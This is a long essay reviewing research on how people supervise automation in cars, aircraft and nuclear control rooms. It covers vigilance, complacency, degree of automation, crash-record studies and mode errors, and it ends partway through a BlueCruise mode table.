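Mackworth's observers mostly had one thing to watch. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America asked what happens when people also have other work. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected any fault it detected. Participants knew that the computer sometimes missed faults and that they had to catch these themselves.

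Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the computer always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the computer caught none of the faults in the last two blocks.

People with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant computer did much worse, and the gap widened over time. They improved when the automation shut down completely but still didn't catch up with the other group. They did equally poorly whether the constant computer was good or bad at catching faults. A participant with the bad one had seven missed faults to catch every ten minutes and still tended to overlook them. The computer's unchanging reliability seems to have caused the poor monitoring, since the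 number of missed faults cannot explain it.

The better-known published version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), tested 40 people and found that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In a version where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied, so the complacency in these experiments depended on competing work. However, the experiments counted missed failures, which don't prove that people checked too rarely. Those who missed a failure may have checked at a sensible rate and been unlucky, or looked at the gauge without taking it in.

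Bainbridge had already rejected one remedy the results might suggest, making automation fail on purpose to keep operators vigilant, because they would stop trusting the system.

### Losing track of the situation

A driver can check the automation regularly and still not understand what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that could advise people or make decisions for them. They varied how much of the decision-making it did, then made it fail. Participants took longer to decide just after a failure than in normal manual work, and the delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the slowdown was smaller when the system had automated only part of the task.

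Endsley and Kiris thought the problem was a shift from active to passive processing. When automation makes the decision, people can skip the step of working out what the information means. This resembles Bainbridge's point about operators arriving early for a shift, because people build a useful picture of the situation by using it. Later researchers combined many experiments to try to find out whether partial automation generally leaves people better prepared for failures.

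### When an easy job shrinks attention

Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that drivers can respond poorly because they have too little to do, as well as because they are overloaded, which is the usual explanation. In their malleable attentional resources theory, the amount of attention a person has available shrinks to fit the work. If the work suddenly becomes harder, a driver who has had a very easy job may not have enough attention to cope, even though the same driver would have managed after a busier journey.

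To test the theory, Young and Stanton compared four levels of vehicle automation, recording drivers' eye movements and using a secondary task to measure their spare mental capacity. Some levels of automation clearly reduced the workload, and the eye-movement data indicated that attentional capacity fell too. *How low is too low?*, a book chapter on tests of the theory, describes an experiment in which 30 people drove a simulator by hand, with adaptive cruise control, with automatic lane centring, and with both together. Young and Stanton concluded that carmakers should use automation to support drivers rather than replace them.

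The evidence that capacity shrinks is indirect. A driver with an easy job who gets less done per second of looking at the secondary task may have less attention available, or may not be trying as hard. Findings also differ on whether supervising is easy. Cabrall and colleagues describe research by Beggiato and others in which people found Level 2 more exhausting than manual driving or Level 3 because they had to supervise continuously. These findings may be compatible, since a dull job can leave a person with time to spare and still be tiring.

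### Where the explanations disagree

All four explanations predict that a driver will respond badly when automation fails, so we can't use a bad response to determine which one is right. They differ more in which conditions should improve or worsen the driver's response. In the table, the effect of rest on vigilance and the effects of a second task on vigilance and complacency come from the experiments above. The other entries are what each explanation implies.

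| Explanation | What goes wrong | After a rest | With a second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals falls with time on watch | Recovers | Worse while waiting for a phone message, better when it arrived |
| Complacency | The person checks too seldom | Little change, because the expectation remains | Much worse |
| Lost situation awareness | The person does not understand the current situation | Worse, because their picture is out of date | Worse, if it takes attention from the road |
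| Shrunken capacity | Too little attention is available for a sudden demand | No change until the work gets harder | Possibly better, if it raises a very low workload |

The disagreement has practical consequences. A carmaker that attributes poor monitoring to fatigue might schedule breaks, but these would do little for a driver who, after a month with the system, expects it to work. If underload is the problem, giving the driver something to do could help, but the complacency experiments suggest that the wrong activity would make monitoring worse. A phone is a particularly bad choice because it also takes the driver's eyes off the road.

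Skill loss develops much more slowly than lapses in attention. It could make even a perfectly attentive driver clumsy at taking over, so tests of attention alone would miss it.

### What drivers do on the road

Early driving studies found problems similar to those seen in the laboratory. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 1999 simulator study by de Waard and others in which about half the participants failed to respond properly to an emergency while the car drove itself. In a 2014 simulator study by Strand and others, more drivers failed to respond at all when the automation controlled steering as well as speed. Victoria Banks and others later watched video of people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust.

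Longer trials show how habits develop. In a four-week trial by MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. These signs included taking both hands off the wheel and using a phone. In 2024 the Institute reported on 14 people who had driven a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, they set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Some learned the timing of the warnings, touched the wheel to clear them, and went back to what they had been doing.

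In March 2026 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, told a hearing that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to focus on their phones or the car's screen. She called the systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements", according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Comparisons between drivers with and without automation need care, because people choose when to switch a system on and may do so on an easy road or because they want to use their phone. Changes in the same drivers over a month are harder to explain this way, although the trials were small.

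### A paid monitor in Tempe

A company might try to avoid these problems by hiring someone to watch, as Uber did when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its modified Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on a route Uber regularly used for testing.

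The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to step in. But the operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision.

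This is close to Bainbridge's account of leftover tasks. Uber's engineers had not found a way to make emergency braking reliable enough, so they left emergencies to a person who otherwise had almost nothing to do. Among the psychological explanations, complacency fits best, and the NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of it. The vigilance decrement fits less well because she was looking at something else rather than watching the road and failing to spot the person ahead.

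The NTSB also blamed Uber's supervision. The company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator, so nobody corrected her behaviour on earlier drives. The crash shows that a job description, training and a wage are not enough to keep someone's eyes on the road, though a single case cannot show how often paid monitors stop watching.

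### Six remedies and their evidence

Cabrall and colleagues collected 34 publications on keeping people engaged as supervisors, in fields from nuclear power to drones, and sorted their recommendations into six groups. Three raters gave one point to the group that best matched each publication's conclusions and half a point to their second choice.

| Remedy | Publications recommending it | Total points |
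|---|---|---|
| Support the person's thinking, for example with clearer information about the automation | About 70% or more | 34.0 |
| Automate less, or for shorter periods | About half | 33.5 |
| Use information about the surroundings and the task | About 70% or more | 32.0 |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | About half | 23.5 |
| Make people feel more responsible, or share control with them | Under 20% | 5.5 |
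| Avoid the supervisory role altogether | About 5% | 3.0 |

These figures are only a rough measure of popularity among researchers. All three raters agreed on the best match for just 6 of the 34 publications, and only two were about cars. Cabrall and colleagues note that they searched for ways of "keeping" attention or engagement in supervisory control, so they were unlikely to find papers that argued against having supervisors at all.

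Automating for shorter periods has some of the most direct experimental support. In 1996 Parasuraman and others found that people monitored better after the system had temporarily handed a task back to them. When another team switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, people performed better with the shorter cycles but worked harder. In a driving simulator, Natasha Merat and others found that people controlled the car better after handovers on a fixed schedule than after handovers triggered by looking away from the road, so the moment a driver becomes distracted is a bad time to return control.

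The evidence for giving drivers clearer information varies with what the display shows. Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee found benefits from a continuous display of how adaptive cruise control was coping with the traffic ahead, including how close it was to its limits. In a 2017 simulator study by Pijnenburg, a display that avoided arbitrary, static icons improved vigilance and made supervising less mentally demanding. Both displays gave the gradual feedback that Norman wanted. Price and others used the car's own movement as feedback. When the car kept less tightly to the centre of the lane, drivers adjusted how much they trusted it.

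Training has a less encouraging record. Practice reduces the vigilance decrement, but a 1991 study found that it helped older people less, and carmakers often present automation as a benefit to older drivers. In many classic vigilance experiments, even young, well-trained and motivated people got worse over time. Rewards look more promising in the short term. Drivers in one simulator study cooperated more with other traffic when they earned virtual currency for it, but the study did not test how well they watched the automation.

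Shared control keeps the driver's hands involved, and a simulator study by Mark Mulder and others found that it improved safety. In 2007, Norman suggested a version in which the car would drive precisely but feel loose and wobbly, to keep the driver careful. Cabrall and colleagues note that this might count as deception, and that carmakers would be unlikely to want their cars to feel unsafe.

Few publications in the survey recommended removing the supervisory role, but Banks and others came to favour doing so after watching Autopilot drivers. They argued that a person should either keep control of the steering or the speed, or have no part in driving. In 2019 Cabrall and colleagues named Ford and Waymo as companies that had chosen to skip automation that needs constant supervision. But Ford now sells BlueCruise, which steers, brakes and accelerates on highways with the driver's hands off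 the wheel, and requires the driver to stay ready to take over at any moment.

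## Whether more automation makes failures worse

About half of the publications that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended automating less, or for shorter periods. That advice assumes that people cope worse with a failure if the machine had been doing more of the work. To test this assumption, researchers need a way to describe how much of a task a machine does, and they have argued about how to do that since the 1970s.

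### Levels and stages

Sheridan and Verplank drew up their 1978 scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment. In the short form that later papers use, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
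7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts regardless of the person.

A navigation app that offers three routes is at level 3. ACC is at about level 7, because it brakes without the driver's approval and the driver finds out from the car's motion. Lane centring is at about the same level for steering.

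A collision warning is hard to place on the scale because it automates much of the task of noticing danger but never chooses an action. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with such cases by dividing a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation.

| Stage | Collision warning | ACC | Lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures distance and closing speed | Measures the gap and the speed of the car ahead | Finds the lane lines |
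| Analysing it | Estimates whether a collision is likely | Compares the gap with the driver's setting | Works out the car's position in the lane |
| Choosing an action | Left to the driver | Selects how hard to brake or accelerate | Selects a steering correction |
| Carrying it out | Left to the driver | Works the brakes and accelerator | Turns the wheels |

Researchers combine levels and stages of automation into a "degree of automation." One system has a higher degree than another if it does more at the same stage, or if it also takes over a later stage. This definition ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, researchers can't say whether a display that marks every hazard on the road is more or less automated than a crude device that only tells the driver when to brake.

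The SAE levels for cars are a different scale and omit some of this. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that SAE excludes automatic emergency braking, even though this braking controls the car's speed. Two cars can therefore have the same SAE level while only one brakes for an obstacle its driver has missed, which matters when comparing crash rates.

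### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help more while it works and hurt more when it fails. Wickens had named this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the farther it falls. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. If the effect holds, an aid that does more will make surgeons faster and more accurate when it is right, but they will perform worse when it is wrong.

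The 18 experiments had measured very different things, and few had reported the size of their effects. Onnasch and colleagues therefore worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and ranked them again by how people did. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. Kendall's tau then gave the agreement between the two rankings, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones:

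τ = (C − D) / √(P(P − T))

Here P is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, and T is the number tied on performance. If an experiment compares three degrees of automation and people do significantly better only with the highest, two of the three pairs agree and one is tied, so τ = 2/√6, or about 0.82. If people had improved significantly at each step, τ would be 1.

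Tau measures how consistently performance changes with the degree of automation, but not how large the differences are. A half-second delay and a ten-second delay therefore count the same if both are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | under 0.001 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
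| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance by hand after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit in routine work is well supported. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double them, leaving only the p-value for routine performance below the usual threshold of 0.05. Results also varied between experiments. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, showed no difference in four, and rose in two.

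Some researchers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would give most of the benefit without the drawbacks. Onnasch and colleagues found no such point, and concluded that each increase seemed to add some risk. Performance after a breakdown did seem to drop steeply when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who still choose their own actions understand the situation better, much as Endsley and Kiris had argued in 1995.

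The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the Berlin group of Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis. If the boundary is real, a collision warning is on the safer side of it and ACC and lane centring are on the other, but none of the six experiments involved driving.

### Professionals in a control room

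The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning thought made the results a poor guide to power plants and cockpits. Only one of those four measured how well people performed after the automation failed. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to their performance. They tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14), so it counted as a tie under the ranking method.

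In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed their own data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Eight licensed crews worked through procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room, both by hand and with three degrees of help from a computer.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One valve stuck open, and the computer could not go on to the next step of the procedure. The crew was supposed to close off the stuck valve with another valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown opened the relief valves again, and the crew had to deal with the same fault in a more stressful situation.

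More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at handling the fault, and it did not change their workload. Their situation awareness went up, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that the operators' ratings of their cooperation with the automation, and of how far it left them out of the loop, differed significantly between the degrees of automation and grew worse as automation increased.

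The same slides describe three other simulator studies. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failures, workload or situation awareness. Its participants were mostly engineers working alone, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that this may explain the result. In a 2009 study, they expected to see crews fall out of the loop while automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. They identified 17 probable cases but did not find the worse performance they had expected.

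The remaining study, from 1998, raised a more basic doubt about whether automation can be sorted into levels. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce their judgements by counting what the plant's automatic devices did. They could get almost any classification, depending on which devices they counted and whether they counted actions or minutes. Several airlines had a similar problem with cockpit policies based on a simple ranking of automation levels. They dropped the policies because pilots use the automatic features in combinations that do not fit such a ranking.

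Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. Their most serious objection was that the fault was in a valve, not in the automation, which was there to help the crew deal with such faults. Better help should produce equal or better results, so the finding would not contradict the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve also stopped the computer from continuing, and that a crew whose computer cannot continue has lost its automation, whatever the cause.

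The measure of situation awareness was also weak. After each scenario, operators filled in a questionnaire rating how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. By the time operators answered, they might also have worked out what they had misunderstood during the scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning thought this criticism unfair, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself used indirect measures of situation awareness, including operators' errors. They were right about the inconsistency, which weakens the meta-analysis but doesn't make their questionnaire a better measure.

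An experiment with only eight crews can easily miss a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect. They again found none in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The 94% figure applies only to an effect of the size they assumed, so a smaller one could still exist. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues thought that the operators' complaints deserved more weight, since the questions that prompted them addressed the disputed issue most directly.

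Tao compared nuclear emergency procedures on paper, on screen and in a more automated computer system, and found a result closer to the lumberjack prediction. As automation increased, operators performed better and had less mental work, but their situation awareness fell. So the nuclear setting alone does not explain why the Halden crews did well.

An experiment that could settle the dispute would need to measure four things in the same professional crews:

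- how well they work at each degree of automation while it functions;
- what they know about the plant's current state just before a failure, such as which valves are open;
- how quickly and correctly they respond when the automation itself stops or recommends a wrong step;
- how much their results vary, so that the researchers can say how large an effect they would have missed.

Wickens and colleagues would be right if crews responded worse to the failure as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning would be right if responses stayed level in an experiment large enough to rule out any decline that matters. Such an experiment is hard to run because people expect trouble after the first failure, so each crew can be truly surprised only once. Eight crews split across four conditions would give only two real surprises per condition. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants*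 (2025) describes one of the new facilities for this work. It was built because the developers of advanced reactors have economic reasons to automate more.

### Does a misleading design count as a failure?

The argument about the stuck valve is partly an argument about the word "failure". In many laboratory studies, the automation simply stops or gives a wrong answer, and participants cannot find out why. Skraaning and Jamieson thought that serious accidents were usually more complicated, and in 2024 they published a classification to help researchers design more realistic experiments. After criticism they revised it, but kept its main categories:

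- *Elementary failures.* Part of the automation breaks, loses power or contains a programming error.
- *Systemic failures.* The automation runs, but its parts combine badly, for example when a faulty sensor supplies a working computer with false data.
- *Human-automation interaction breakdowns.* The design does not suit the people who use it, perhaps because it conceals what state the system is in.
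- *Human and organisational slips or misconceptions.* Someone switches the system off by accident, for example, or an employer provides too little training.

Under this scheme, the stuck valve caused a systemic failure, so the Halden experiment counts as a test of automation failure, although it does not under the narrower definition that Wickens and colleagues used.

The journal that published the classification invited comments and received fifteen. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule, and Knowledge Taxonomy* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that automation fails whenever it prevents people from exercising meaningful control. By this definition, equipment can fail while doing exactly what its designers programmed. The paper's main example is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system involved in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. If the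 autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds when a sensor showed it too high relative to the airflow, and repeated this for as long as those conditions held. When the sensor was wrong, the software worked as programmed and pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally.

Van Paassen and colleagues also discuss cars that brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The error usually starts in a sensor or in the software that interprets camera images, but the car brakes faster than a driver can react, and the driver has no quick way to override it. Engineers could make these events rarer by repairing the image software and less dangerous by giving the driver a way to cancel the braking. A definition that covered only the faulty software would leave out the missing override.

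Others wanted to shift the emphasis away from the machine's faults. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how the interface conveys what automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed" but an unsafe event still follows. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a larger system of several people and several machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, examined the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand, and worried that the term could still leave operators with the blame.

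Skraaning and Jamieson resisted expanding the concept of automation failure much further. If every bad outcome counts as one, nobody can design an experiment that compares failures with anything else. They accepted that no one had yet shown that people respond differently to each category of failure, and had begun simulator experiments on systemic failures to find out.

A misleading design should count as a failure when predicting how drivers will respond, because a driver cannot tell a broken part from a badly designed one. For example, the grey steering-wheel symbol in the Volvo and Mercedes cars worked as intended but was easy to overlook. SAE's standard defines system failures as malfunctions only, so a count based on that definition would leave out the symbol.

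The kind of failure also affects how far experiments apply to real roads. For one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on driving automation and matched 93 studies to the classification. In 82 of them, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two involved a systemic failure, the type that brought down the two 737s, so driving researchers know very little about that type.

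### What crash records add

Even a perfect experiment on failures would not show whether more automation makes a car safer overall, because that also depends on how often the automation fails and how many crashes it prevents the rest of the time. Suppose a driver must step in to prevent a crash 50 times in a million miles, and more automation raises the chance that the driver fails to do so from 1% to 2%. That adds half a crash per million miles, so the automation makes the car safer only if it prevents more than half a crash over the same distance.

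Crash records combine both effects. The most careful comparison for partial automation is *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). She studied 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, using police reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022, and identified each car's features from its identification number. She compared crashes per mile, allowing for the state, the model year, the driver's age and gender, and the car's other safety features. Her main comparison was limited to motorways and similar roads, and to the crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car hits the one ahead or drifts out of its lane.

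IIHS (2024) reports the results for the Rogue as reductions compared with cars that had no crash avoidance features.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Fewer crashes into the car ahead | Fewer lane departure crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB | 49% | – |
| Collision warning, AEB and ACC | 54% | – |
| Lane departure prevention | – | No significant effect |
| ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, with crash avoidance features | 62% | 44% |

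Taken at face value, these figures favour partial automation. Cars with ProPILOT had 38 crashes for every 100 in unequipped cars, a 62% reduction, while cars with only the warning and AEB had 51. Cars with ProPILOT therefore had about a quarter fewer crashes than cars with only the warning and AEB.

Cicchino tested this by looking at crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT there, and below 37 mph it centres the car only when following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, most of its advantage should have disappeared on these roads. The advantage was just as large, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights are one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

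In the BMWs, neither lane departure prevention nor partial automation significantly changed the rate of lane departure crashes. Cicchino could not fairly compare crashes into the car ahead, because BMWs with ACC also had better emergency braking. On some models, the basic version worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at all speeds. This difference in braking may also explain why the Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, had earlier found that claims for damage to other people's property were 25% lower for BMWs with ACC and AEB, but only 13% lower for those with AEB but no ACC. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

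Cicchino did not know whether any system was on at the time of a crash, which is the main limitation of her study. If drivers used partial automation for a fifth of their motorway miles, and it prevented 30% of crashes while it was on, the overall rate would fall by only 6%. A study like hers could easily miss a benefit or harm of that size. The cars are also old, and newer systems may perform differently. Her results are good evidence against a large benefit from owning these systems, but they cannot show what happens while a driver is using one.

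Studies that compare driving with the system on and off have a different problem, because drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. In 2021, US interstates carried 26% of miles travelled but had only 10% of crashes. When Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for road type in 2024, the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank. A 2022 comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free system, found no meaningful difference in crash risk on motorways.

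In a field study, Cadillac drivers using Super Cruise, a partial automation system, were less likely to brake hard than when they drove by hand or with adaptive cruise control alone in similar conditions. Hard braking often means that a driver noticed a problem late, so the difference could be a real advantage of partial automation. But it could also arise because drivers switched the system off, or avoided using it, when they expected trouble.

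The newer evidence of large benefits concerns features that step in only when danger arises. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims for 2015–2023 Mazdas, which compared six bundles of features and four features offered separately. The features included emergency braking, lane departure prevention and automatic high beams. The largest reduction in claims was 39%, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance Claims* (2026). The average claim cost more, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because the features had prevented many cheap, low-speed collisions.

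These features are also consistent with the lumberjack argument, although the claims data cannot test it. Emergency braking acts by itself, so it is highly automated for a moment, but the driver does all the driving until then. If it fails to brake, a driver who was steering and watching the road has the same chance of reacting as in a car without it, unless they had come to rely on it.

Cars with no human supervisor are at the other extreme. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Overall, they estimated that Waymo's crash involvement rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. They had to judge which crashes the police would have recorded, and gaps in crash reporting make such comparisons uncertain. Still, a 68% difference is hard to explain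 by misclassified minor crashes alone. A driverless Waymo is far more automated than a car with ProPILOT, but it does not depend on a passenger to take the wheel within seconds when something goes wrong.

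## Wrong beliefs about what the car will do

Someone who must step in when automation fails needs to know what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Accident analysts use the term "process model" for a controller's understanding of the thing it controls, and a person's process model is their mental model. A driver with a wrong mental model can be alert and looking straight at a hazard, yet still do the wrong thing or fail to act.

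### Mode errors and automation surprises

Many machines respond differently to the same input depending on their current setting, or mode. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats mode error as a joint breakdown because it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which one input has several meanings.

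The crew of Air Inter Flight 148 probably made such an error on 20 January 1992, as their Airbus A320 approached Strasbourg in the dark. The dial that controlled the descent set an angle in degrees in one mode and a vertical speed in feet per minute in another. The crew needed an angle of about 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 to 900 feet a minute at approach speed. Instead, the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The display would have shown −3.3 for the angle and −33 for the vertical speed. French investigators could not prove what the crew had intended, but they considered a mix-up between the modes among the most likely explanations. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed in four digits.

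Pilots had to turn that dial themselves, but newer automation can change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that this creates another kind of mode error, in which a pilot misses the change and goes wrong by failing to act.

In one simulator study, 20 airline pilots flew a mission that included an aborted take-off. Thirteen did not realise that the automation was controlling the engines' thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Another three knew how the automation worked but failed to use that knowledge in time. Only four responded correctly, and one of them was following the standard procedure without understanding why.

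People usually discover such a mismatch when the automation does something they did not expect or fails to do something they did. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) calls this an automation surprise. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate command, the crew had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Crews generally noticed the problem from the aircraft's movement, after the displays had failed to alert them, which sometimes left too little time to recover.

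### A gear lever that hid the gear

Mode errors can happen without any automation. In April 2016 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.1 million cars worldwide, including Jeep Grand Cherokees, because drivers were getting out without shifting into Park. The gear lever sprang back to the centre after every shift, so it looked and felt the same in Park, Reverse and Drive, and drivers had to read a small indicator to tell which gear they were in. A traditional lever stays where the driver puts it, so the driver can see and feel which gear the car is in.

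Getting out of the car is safe in Park but dangerous in any other gear. The cars already sounded a chime and displayed a message if the driver opened the door with the engine running and the car out of Park, but some drivers got out anyway. The company knew of 41 possibly related injuries when it announced the recall. Two months later, a recalled Grand Cherokee rolled down a driveway in Los Angeles and killed its owner, the actor Anton Yelchin.

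Fiat Chrysler's repair was software that shifts the car into Park if the driver starts to get out. The lever remained as confusing as before, but the software corrects the error when a driver wrongly believes the car is already in Park, which is more dependable than another warning.

### Finding the mismatch on paper

Designers can look for these problems before anyone drives the car. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a method that uses two models. One lists the machine's possible states and the inputs that move it from one to another. The other does the same for the states a reasonable user would believe the machine to be in. The analyst gives both models the same inputs and looks for a sequence after which they disagree. If the number of states is limited, a computer can try every sequence.

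Rushby's example came from a NASA simulator study. A captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off at a chosen height. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off and, as designed, disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and with capture disarmed, nothing limited the climb. The captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500.

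A plausible mental model has a simpler rule, that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot disarms it. Three inputs are enough to expose the difference:

1. The pilot arms capture. In both the machine and the mental model, the aircraft will level off.
2. The aircraft gets near the chosen height. The machine has changed mode, but it will still level off, so the change does no harm yet.
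3. The pilot selects a new rate of climb. In the mental model the aircraft will still level off. The real one will keep climbing.

The method's weak point is the list of believed states, because nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly. Rushby bases the list on training materials or on what specialists think a pilot would expect. A disagreement between the believed and actual states therefore shows that a pilot could be surprised, but not how many pilots would be. Simulator trials with real pilots can measure that, but they cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

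Even a perfect mental model may not prevent mistakes. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses a mistake that Degani made with ordinary cruise control. He had set it at 40 mph in slow, rainy traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot to coast, but just below 40 mph the system took over again and drove the car into a normally busy intersection. It was late, and no other cars were there.

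Degani knew how cruise control worked. But the switches were in the same position whether the system was merely on or was engaged and temporarily overridden, and no light showed which, so he could tell the two states apart only from memory. The captain in Rushby's example could have avoided his surprise by understanding the autopilot better, whereas Degani needed an indicator.

### The same test on BlueCruise

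Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode that works on certain mapped motorways and a hands-required mode that also works elsewhere. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both modes in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. A camera checks the driver's gaze in both modes, and in hands-required mode the car also checks for pressure on the steering wheel. Drivers can set a speed of up to 80 mph in hands-free mode and 113 mph in hands-required mode. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode.

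Suppose a driver believes that hands-free mode lasts until they turn it off or leave the mapped road. The comparison then runs as follows.

| Input | BlueCruise's mode | Mode the driver believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
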